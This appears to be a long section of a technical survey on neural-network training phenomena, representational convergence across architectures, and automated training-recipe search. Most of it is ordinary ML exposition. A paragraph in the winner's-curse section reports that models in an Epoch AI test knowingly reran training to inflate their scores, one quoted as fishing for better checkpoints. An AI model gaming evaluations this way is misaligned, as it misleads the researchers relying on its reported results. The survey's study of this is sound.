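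Results conflict on whether grokking requires weight decay. The networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) never grokked without weight decay or some other regularization, but those in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) did so under plain gradient descent. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the conflict to rounding errors. If the correct answer's score is far enough above the others, the computer rounds away the other terms in softmax's sum of exponentials, the loss becomes exactly zero and the correct answer stops contributing to the gradient. The necessary lead is roughly 7 in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 in 32-bit and 36 in 64-bit.

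As in a linear classifier, larger scores keep lowering the loss after every training example is classified correctly, so without weight decay the correct class's lead over the others grows until rounding errors stop learning. In the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, generalization stopped when these errors began, which was later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly let networks grok without weight decay, even though their weight norm rose substantially. Removing the part of the gradient that only scales up the scores eliminated most of the delay before generalization. The networks that grokked under plain gradient descent were trained with squared error, which involves no softmax.

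Grokking does not require a falling weight norm, but a falling norm can still predict the timing when weight decay drives the process. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of equal width generalized at similar weight norms, with a spread of about 15%, and changing the activation function altered how quickly they reached those norms. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes the earlier evidence for a threshold norm at which networks generalize as purely observational, and cites a study in which networks grokked on digits and film reviews while their norms increased.

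The learning rate also matters because each step of gradient descent shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 that varied only these two settings. Depending on the combination, the same network memorized, grokked, fitted the data and then lost the fit, or never fitted it.

| Outcome | Learning rate | Weight decay | Shrinkage per step |
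|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 0.87 | 0.000033 | 0.003% |
| Grokked | 2.36 | 0.000118 | 0.028% |
| Fitted, then forgot | 1.43 | 0.001248 | 0.18% |
| Never fitted | 28.7 | 0.000190 | 0.54% |

*One example of each outcome from* A Spectral Theory of Grokking. *The last column is the product of the two settings.*

The grokking run reached 90% accuracy on new sums after 8,300 steps. By then, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights to 10% of their initial size in that run and to 79% in the run that memorized.

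Muon usually shortens the delay before grokking. Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, found that networks grokked after an average of 103 passes over the data with Muon and 153 with AdamW, mostly on modular arithmetic. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, separated Muon's components and found that the speedup came from equalizing the singular values. On addition, a version with only this component took 1,744 steps to grok, full Muon took 1,856 and AdamW took 2,372. At grokking, the largest singular value with Muon was about a third of that with AdamW, so the two optimizers had reached different solutions.

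Muon's advantage is not general. It disappeared on addition at three times the learning rate, at least when measured by the first step at which accuracy passed 95%. On subtraction, full Muon took 8,925 steps and AdamW took 5,850. AdamW also tended to fall back below 95% after first reaching it, so the size of Muon's advantage depends on whether the measure requires accuracy to stay above 95%.

### Double descent

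In the classical account of generalization, test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, because small models cannot represent the pattern in the data and large ones also fit the noise. In double descent, test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit every training example exactly, and then falls again as the model grows further.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this by fitting curves to n noisy points with p polynomials. When p is below n, there is a single best fit. When p equals n, the only perfect fit passes through every noisy point and can swing wildly between them. When p exceeds n, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients, as in the two-weight example. High-degree polynomials in their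 standard form need larger coefficients than low-degree ones to have the same effect, so in this solution the low-degree polynomials fit the main pattern and the high-degree ones make small corrections to fit the noise.

Lavie and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to strengthen or weaken the preference for low degrees. This changed the error above the threshold but not below it, where there was only one best fit.

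Regularization can remove the peak. Linear regression estimates a coefficient for each direction in the data by dividing a measurement by σ, the strength of the data's variation along that direction. Noise of size ε therefore causes an error of ε/σ. Near the interpolation threshold, some values of σ are almost zero, so the errors become enormous. A penalty of strength λ on the squared coefficients replaces 1/σ with

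σ/(σ² + λ)

If ε is 0.1 and σ is 0.01, the error without a penalty is 10. A penalty of 0.01 reduces the error to 0.1 and shrinks the coefficient of a strong direction, with σ = 1, by only 1%. But the penalty also suppresses nearly all of any real signal along the weak direction.

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proved that for certain linear models, using the best regularization penalty at each size makes test performance improve steadily with more data or more parameters. Its experiments found that tuned penalties also reduce the double descent peak in test error in neural networks. The peak is therefore partly due to too little regularization, and someone who compared model sizes without retuning the penalty could mistake it for a harmful effect of size.

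Language models usually train on most of their text once and have many more training tokens than parameters, so they do not come close to fitting their data exactly. A model trained many times over on a small, heavily filtered dataset would come closer, and its developers would have more reason to tune weight decay at each model size.

### Edge of stability

Gradient descent becomes unstable if its steps are too large for the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so a step with learning rate η moves x to

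x' = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires the curvature λ to be below 2/η. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step overshoots the minimum but ends 10% closer to it. At 210, each step ends 10% farther away, and after 50 steps the distance has grown 117-fold.

A network's sharpness is the curvature of its loss in the direction where it curves most, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In classical theory, the learning rate η should be small enough to keep the sharpness safely below 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained small image classifiers with gradient descent on the full dataset. They found that the sharpness rose until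 it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. The loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

In one run with a learning rate of η = 0.01, the weights began to oscillate once the sharpness passed 2/η = 200. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training then recovered. In another run, cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 made the sharpness climb again until it reached the new threshold of 300. When the steps were so small that the sharpness never reached the threshold, it rose from 6.3 to 2,228 in one standard network. The learning rate therefore limits how sharp a solution gradient descent can reach.

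The quadratic formula explains the threshold but not the recovery, which depends on how the curvature changes as the weights oscillate. It also does not explain why sharpness rises. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if it starts below the level the learning rate permits.

Adam has a different threshold because it averages successive gradients. At the edge, x changes sign at every step, so the gradients in the average largely cancel. If the average keeps a share β of its old value and takes 1 − β from the new gradient, it settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the current gradient. The threshold is then

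λ = (2/η) · (1 + β)/(1 − β)

which is 38/η for the usual β of 0.9, or 3,800 when η is 0.01. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, confirmed this value in full-batch training. It applies to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each parameter's step. Adam can respond to a sharper direction by taking smaller steps along it, so the original sharpness can continue to rise. Adam may consequently end in much sharper solutions than gradient descent. Weight decay also lowers the threshold, but Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, show that for gradient descent the reduction is only the strength of the decay, for instance from 200 to 199.9.

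Language models also train at the edge of stability, though not always. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from AdamW runs with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further training at various learning rates. They first had to cancel out slightly negative curvature, which makes the simulation diverge at any learning rate η, because 1 − ηλ is above 1 when the curvature λ is negative. In a typical case, the corrected simulation stayed stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate.

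The effect vanished with small batches or once the learning rate had decayed far enough. Too high a learning rate could push training well past the edge of stability. With a peak rate of 0.04, the simulations became unstable at about a tenth of the learning rate in use, and the final loss was worse.

Learning rate decay lets sharpness grow because a lower learning rate raises the threshold for instability. Kalra and colleagues measured this in OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, by finding how large a training step could be before it increased the loss. After an early drop, sharpness rose throughout pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and the shorter stage that followed. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds the same trend in five language models and argues that the sharper models change more during fine-tuning. The pretraining schedule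 can therefore affect how much a model later forgets.

Muon shows only part of this pattern. In the quadratic example, three things happen at the same threshold: a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses that step, and training is on the verge of instability. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that these no longer happen together under a version of Muon without momentum, in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Muon's steps are the same size however small the gradient is, so Chen and colleagues measured curvature relative to the gradient. This relative sharpness still leveled off near a threshold, but successive steps were far from exact reversals. We can therefore infer much less about Muon's steps than about gradient descent's from whether the loss is about to rise.

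### Lazy training and feature learning

A network can fit its data while hardly changing its weights, which researchers call lazy training. Its features stay nearly fixed, so the network behaves like a kernel method. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the features adapt to the task.

The size of the initial weights can determine whether a network's kernel, which measures how strongly the output responds to a training step, stays nearly constant during training or changes a lot. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, u and v, minus its initial value, and training has to raise the output from 0 to 1. If both weights start at 10, they only have to reach 10.05, but if both start at 0.1, they have to reach about 1. The kernel of this network is u² + v², so it rises by 1% in the first case and about a hundredfold in the second. A theory that treats the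 kernel as constant would therefore describe the first network almost exactly but be useless for the second.

Lavie and colleagues explain that under a common scaling of the initial weights, each weight moves less as the network gets wider, and an infinitely wide network has a fixed kernel. Maximal update parameterization prevents this, so the same architecture can approach either regime as it widens, depending on the parameterization.

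Theories of lazy training mispredict networks that learn features, though they are popular because a fixed kernel makes the mathematics tractable. They imply that curvature stays constant, but Cohen and colleagues saw it rise several hundredfold in an ordinary network. They also imply that a network whose initial features suit the task poorly will keep doing badly on new examples. Grokking is a counterexample if, as *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* argues, it occurs when a network that first memorized using its initial features starts to learn better ones. In the paper's experiments, networks that started out less lazy had a shorter delay before generalizing and reached a good test loss.

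Conversely, a theory of feature learning could wrongly predict early improvement on new examples for a lazy network, which may not improve on them for a long time. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) analyzes networks that pass through both regimes. According to the summary in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), a network with initial weights of scale α and weight decay λ switches from a kernel solution to a maximum-margin one after a time of order (1/λ)·log α. This time has the same form as the delay that Liu and colleagues derived from the weight norm, so both explanations imply that largely the same settings control grokking.

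Large language models appear to learn features during pretraining, because their curvature changes throughout. Fine-tuning can stay closer to the starting weights, and whether that helps depends on the goal. When Kalra and colleagues continued training OLMo-2 on mathematical text, high learning rates and little of the original data gave the best math scores but lowered general knowledge scores. A moderate learning rate and a mixture with about 60% original data best balanced the two.

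### Neural collapse

Neural collapse happens in classifiers that keep training after they have fitted their data. The last layer's representations of all examples in a class converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out at equal angles. This pattern depends on how the optimizer applies weight decay, so it is not a general property of trained classifiers.

Adam's original form adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales the sum, so weights with large gradients decay more slowly. AdamW applies the decay separately, shrinking all weights by the same fraction. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026), classifiers collapsed when trained with Adam but not with AdamW. Experiments that mixed the two kinds of decay while holding the total constant confirmed that coupling the decay to the gradient was critical for collapse. All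 the mixtures gave similar validation accuracy, so collapse was not necessary for good generalization. The paper also proves that sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, cannot reach collapse with decoupled decay.

Language models are a less natural setting for collapse, because they choose among many thousands of tokens of very unequal frequency and stop training long before they fit their data. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) still finds signs of collapse that strengthen with size and training across hundreds of models. Models with more collapse generalized better, even at a fixed scale. This correlation does not show that collapse improves generalization, and the classifier results are evidence that it doesn't. The classifier results also suggest that language models trained with AdamW may move towards collapse without ever reaching it.

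### Recipes without these ingredients

| Phenomenon | Required ingredient | What weakens or removes it | In language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Repeated training on little data, usually with large initial weights and weak weight decay | Smaller initial weights, stronger decay or more data | Not expected when most text is new |
| Double descent | A model just large enough to fit its data, with weak regularization | Well-tuned regularization | Not expected in a single pass over the data |
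| Edge of stability | A learning rate high enough for rising sharpness to reach the threshold | Enough learning-rate decay, or small batches | Common with AdamW, partly preserved with Muon |
| Lazy training | Large initial weights, or great width with unsuitable scaling | Smaller initial weights or maximal update parameterization | Pretraining appears to be mostly outside this regime |
| Neural collapse | Long training with weight decay coupled to the gradient | Decoupled decay, as in AdamW | Partial, and stronger in larger models |

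A network trained without these ingredients can still generalize well. Small initial weights remove the delay in grokking, tuned regularization removes the peak in double descent, and classifiers that do not show neural collapse are about as accurate as those that do. Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated grokking on arithmetic by fixing the weight norm at a small value. A researcher looking for grokking under a recipe like Marin's, which also fixes the size of the weights, might therefore not see it even if the network learned the general rule.

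Numerical rules are riskier to carry over. Applying gradient descent's threshold of 2/η to Adam would be wrong by a factor of 19, even before accounting for Adam's rescaling, and a new optimizer could need a different measure of curvature. If a new recipe scales the initial weights in a way that makes networks lazier as they get wider, its small models will learn features that its large ones do not, and results from the small models will be a poor guide to the large ones.

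## Whether different recipes learn the same internal representations

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for that input. Two networks can reach the same loss, or even give identical outputs, with quite different representations. Researchers who study how networks work internally need to know how common this is, because findings about one network carry over to another only if the two have similar representations. Those findings should survive a change of recipe if representations come mainly from the data, but a new recipe could make many of them obsolete if representations come mainly from the training process.

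### Two measures of similarity

To compare two networks' internal representations, researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare how each one arranges them relative to one another. Comparing activations directly doesn't work, because layers differ in width and two networks can store the same information along different directions.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. For each network, subtract the average representation and take the inner product of every pair of inputs. If K_ij is the result for inputs i and j in the first network and L_ij the result in the second, then

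CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

CKA is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. The mutual nearest-neighbor score ignores distances. It is the fraction of each input's k nearest neighbors that the two networks share, averaged over all inputs.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose three networks each assign one number to each of six words. The CKA between two networks is then the squared correlation between their numbers.

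| Network | cat | dog | apple | pear | car | truck | CKA with A | Neighbor score with A (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 16 | 21 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

*Worked example.*

Network B keeps every pair of related words together but moves the pairs around, so it matches A perfectly on neighbors and poorly on CKA. Network C keeps the overall order but breaks up the pairs, so it matches A well on CKA and poorly on neighbors.

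CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which representations vary most. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that it also rises with network width, even when two networks have nothing in common. If two representations of width d are pure noise, their CKA over n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 at a width of 256 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. The effect is smaller for real representations, which vary mainly along a few directions, but wide networks can still appear similar merely because they are wide.

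The neighbor score has a chance level of k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 1% for 10 neighbors among 1,024 inputs. But its meaning changes with the number of inputs, because the closest of a thousand photographs may still be very different from the original. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reporting only the best match also inflates both measures, since deeper networks offer more chances of a high score.

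### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data, objectives and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models. They gave Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, and checked whether each image had the same neighbors as its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

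"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes for different models learning similar representations. Each extra task or training example rules out some representations, so fewer remain that suit a general-purpose model. Larger networks can also come closer to the best representation, if there is one. Finally, a bias toward simple solutions narrows the choice further, especially in larger networks. The first cause depends on the data and the objective. Simplicity bias depends partly on the optimizer, so convergence could weaken under an optimizer with less of this bias than SGD.

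Huh and colleagues also show how data could determine a representation completely. Some models learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under this objective, the ideal inner product between observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If two events coincide eight times as often as chance would produce, the value is log 8, or about 2.1, whether the model learns about them from photographs or from text. This argument requires every event to leave a distinct trace in both kinds of data. Photographs and captions each leave things out, so it applies to them only approximately, and it says nothing about models with unrelated objectives.

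### Corrections for chance and scale

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and text with 204 pairs of models and corrected the scores for chance. They shuffled the inputs many times so that images and captions no longer matched, and recalculated the scores each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. The corrected score is zero at the level that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. If that level is 0.5 and the maximum is 1, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

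The correction removed much of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry. The correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the difference in results is not simply a contrast between local and global structure.

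Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement on neighbors is coarse. Among 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1%, which can include quite dissimilar things. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million image–caption pairs, the score for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. The score for the closest 1% hardly changed, so images and text do share broad categories.

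The tendency of more capable models to have more closely matching representations also weakened. Among newer language models, it did not continue when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly did when measured by tests closer to ordinary text prediction. More detailed captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words.

Models that work with the same type of input agreed much better. Their neighbor scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large searches, and six language models ordered the descriptions within each category of photographs almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Images and text therefore each seem to lead to a consistent fine structure that differs from the other's. This favors data as the main influence, but the language models' similar objectives and training methods could explain part of their agreement.

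### Transformers and state-space models

A finer comparison looks for individual features that two networks share. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba state-space model of similar size. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things because of superposition, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens.

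| Compared with Pythia's features | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia model with new autoencoders | 0.81 |

*Results from Wang and colleagues.*

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the random seed did. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features matched less well, even between the two Pythia models.

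Wang and colleagues also compared the mechanism that continues a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. Its structure was similar in both networks, except that Mamba often stores information about a token one position later. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) compared Mamba-130M, the size Wang and colleagues used, with a smaller Pythia model and likewise found no systematic divergence. However, some Mamba features combined unrelated formatting oddities that the transformer kept separate.

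Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers pass the output of one network's early layers through a simple learned conversion into the other's later layers. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applied this test to models that predict how a visual environment will change. Several pairs of high-quality models could still plan successfully after stitching, although architecture limited which pairs were compatible.

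These results suggest that architecture has a modest effect when the rest of the recipe stays the same. Wang and colleagues' two models had the same training text, tokenizer and objective, so their similarity does not show what would happen if one of those changed.

### One image from two kinds of network

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest counterexample to convergence. It uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the center and outputting a color. There was no target picture. Users chose their favorites from 15 pictures, and NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, produced the next generation by changing the networks' weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Users could continue from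 each other's discoveries, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered network that performs the same calculation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it with SGD to reproduce the skull. The resulting picture looked identical to the original.

The input is only a position in the picture, so each neuron's output across all positions can be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The SGD network assembled the skull from irregular patches, and no layer before the last was symmetric. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity, such as symmetry,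 in several unconnected places, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other.

To test the difference, the researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, some weights changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, and most changes kept the picture symmetric. In the SGD network, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. A network can preserve symmetry by computing both sides from a shared value. For example, a neuron that computes e^(−x²) gives the same output at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so anything calculated from that output and the vertical position is symmetric, whatever the later weights are. A network that builds the two sides separately loses the symmetry as soon as one side changes.

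The contrast persisted when Kumar and colleagues varied weights along random directions, so it is unlikely that the SGD network looked fractured only because of the directions they first examined. They found the same pattern with images of a butterfly and an apple, and SGD networks with a more conventional activation function were also fractured.

But these networks differ greatly from language models. Each one learned a single picture and saw every pixel in training, so there were no new inputs on which the fractured network could do worse. Training on a single picture also puts little pressure on a network to represent symmetry only once. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might produce a more unified representation, but did not test this. Their evidence from language models is indirect. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with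 chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer had this problem, but its correct answers are not enough to tell whether it uses the same method for both.

The comparison also changed several parts of the recipe at once. The evolved network started small and grew, and people, who tend to like symmetry, selected its ancestors. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, the evolutionary algorithm NEAT evolved networks to reproduce fixed Picbreeder images. These networks were much larger than the originals, a possible sign of fracturing. Aiming directly at a target may therefore contribute more to fracturing than using gradients does.

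### Changing the objective or the learning rule

The models in most convergence studies learned from overlapping internet data by gradient descent, and the language models also shared an objective. The similarity of their representations is therefore weak evidence about what a model would learn from a recipe without one of these ingredients. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may also have pushed models towards similar designs.

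The training objective appears to have a large effect on the representations a model learns. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. The models grouped by objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture or size. On ImageNet, many pairs of models performed well despite having dissimilar representations. However, the study cannot fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because only models trained on images with text had used the largest datasets.

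Experiments with other learning rules are smaller and less direct. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) compared SGD with a genetic algorithm and with an evolutionary form of pretraining that does not optimize the task. Representations developed differently under this pretraining than under the other two methods, and later training by gradient descent was faster and followed a different course. This fits the suspicion that optimizing directly for a target affects how representations develop, whether or not the method uses gradients.

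*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) compared networks with human brain scans under four learning rules, including backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients. Training made the networks less similar to the brain's first visual processing area under every rule. An apparent advantage for two of the alternatives came from a software error, and after the correction one of them, predictive coding, reduced the similarity more than backpropagation did. These results do not show that the rules lead to the same representation, because two rules can each make a network less similar to the brain in different ways.

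Dragutinović and colleagues changed only the optimizer in their translation task, keeping the network, data and objective the same. The network trained with SGD used one shared four-dimensional representation for all seven input formats. The network trained with a simplified version of Muon memorized its training pairings and used many more directions, which resembles a fractured representation. SGD therefore does not always produce fractured representations, and whether fracturing occurs probably depends on how much the task rewards reuse.

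### Data and training in number representations

The best evidence separating the effects of data from those of the training process comes from work on how language models represent numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, which are the lists of values a model assigns to each number's token. In transformers, state-space models and much older word embeddings, they found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The same patterns appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, so no neural network is needed to produce them.

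Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. They trained three networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens.

| System | Repeats every 10 numbers | Last-digit score (0 is chance, 100 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent network) | Yes | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes, more strongly than the transformer | About 0 |
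| Number frequencies in the text | Yes | About 0 |

*Results from Fu and colleagues.*

The repeating pattern means only that the average embedding differs from one last digit to another. If numbers with the same last digit are scattered widely along the directions in which the averages differ, the groups overlap and the classifier fails, as it did for the LSTM. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, raised the LSTM's score above chance.

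Whether a linear classifier could read the last digit also depended on the data. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is, the transformer's embeddings kept the repeating pattern, but its score on the last digit fell to chance. Changing the optimizer affected the score too, without removing the pattern. The data alone therefore explains the pattern, but a linear classifier can read the last digit only with a suitable combination of data, architecture and optimizer. Comparing only the pattern would have missed this difference between the LSTM and the transformer.

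The training process had even more influence when networks learned only addition. When each answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation varied with the optimizer. Answers that took several tokens required the network to calculate remainders after division by 1,000, which led to a circular representation of numbers. Fu and colleagues thus found that the optimizer mattered less when fewer solutions worked, as Huh and colleagues' first proposed cause of convergence would predict.

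## Automated recipe search and what it selects for

People chose nearly all the recipe changes described so far, usually for a reason they could state, whereas an automated search selects recipes by score. The regularities that hold for the winning recipes therefore depend on what the search's agents propose and what the scoring favors.

### The search loop

Most searches repeat four steps:

1. Propose a change to the current best recipe, usually as an edit to the training code.
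2. Train a small model with the edited recipe.
3. Keep the edit if the score improves, and otherwise discard it.
4. Retest the winners on larger models, and keep those that still win.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this loop in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Their system, ASI-Arch, is a group of language-model agents that redesigned DeltaNet, a linear-attention network. The agents ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art at that size, and trained the best five at 1.3 billion.

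Agents usually see the results of earlier trials before they propose the next one. In one task that Ning and colleagues used, a model had to fit into 16 megabytes and predict web text well after ten minutes of training. Over 200 attempts, the loss fell by 0.73% with the record of earlier trials and by 0.33% without it. The same method works for any quantity that agents can measure with little compute, including scores for alignment training methods.

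### The winner's curse

Two training runs of the same recipe give slightly different scores, partly because they use different random seeds. The recipe that scores highest among many therefore tends to have been lucky as well as good, an effect known as the winner's curse.

Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates once each. Their true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in each score also has a standard deviation of 1. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best observed score averages about 4.6. Half the variance in the scores comes from true effects, so on average half of the winner's score does too, and its true effect averages about 2.3.

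If the true effects have a standard deviation of τ and the noise one of σ, the real share of the winner's score is on average

τ²/(τ² + σ²)

When most edits do very little, τ is small and the winner's curse gets worse. With τ at 0.5 and σ still at 1, the winner scores about 3.6 but has a true effect of 0.7.

A new run of the winning recipe gives an unbiased estimate of its effect, because luck in that run played no part in the selection. Repeating every test can also lead to a better choice. With the same 1,000 training runs, a search could test 125 candidates eight times each. The best average score would then be about 2.7, and that recipe's true effect would be about 2.4, slightly better than before despite the search testing fewer candidates.

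The error can persist when a loop builds on its winners. If the loop compares later candidates with the current recipe's lucky score, it rejects some real improvements. Any harmful edits it accepts accumulate. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) found such accumulation in loops that improve agents' prompts, skills and memories. Across seven methods and six models, the proposals included helpful changes, but selection did no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones.

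Training recipes are easier to compare because the loss varies little between runs. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), agents tried to cut the number of steps that a 124-million-parameter language model needs to reach a loss of 3.28. To claim a record, they had to train a recipe eight times on fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28 would pass about one time in a thousand, but testing 1,000 such recipes would give a 63% chance of at least one false record.

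In 62 of about 100 runs in that experiment, agents measured the noise themselves instead of relying on the estimate in their instructions, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, agents also found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss, though much less than changing the seed does. Comparing two recipes on a shared seed therefore let them detect smaller differences without extra compute.

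Agents can also exploit the winner's curse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training method. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would raise their scores. Their transcripts show they recognized this would inflate the results, and Anthropic's Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

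### Scale mismatch

A search that ranks recipes on small models can discard the best recipe for large models even if its measurements are perfect. This would happen if, at k times the compute of the search's test runs, the current recipe had a reducible loss of k^-0.050 and a new one had 1.05·k^-0.060.

| Compute, k | Current recipe | New recipe | Compute-equivalent gain of the new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
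| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.4x |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.915 | 0.6x |
| 130 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 1.0x |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 1.5x |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.458 | 6.0x |

*Worked example.*

The curves cross where k^0.010 equals 1.05, at a k of about 130. A search at k = 1 rejects the recipe that is 5% worse there.

Retesting winners on larger models does not correct this mistake, because the rejected recipe is never retested. It corrects only the opposite mistake, choosing a recipe that wins the small test but loses at larger sizes. For example, a recipe with a reducible loss of 0.95·k^-0.040 looks 5% better in the small test but falls behind at a k of about 170, so a large enough retest would catch the mistake. The Evolved Transformer is a real example, since it beat the plain transformer only at the smallest size.

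A search could instead test every candidate at two sizes and compare the slopes. In the table, the new recipe's disadvantage shrinks from 5% to 2.6% when compute rises tenfold, a change of roughly 0.035 for a reducible loss of about 1.5. Prime Intellect's rule for records implies that single runs in its task vary by only about 0.0013, so noise would not hide the change, but poor tuning at one of the two sizes easily could. Adding the larger test also means that each candidate takes about 11 times as much compute.

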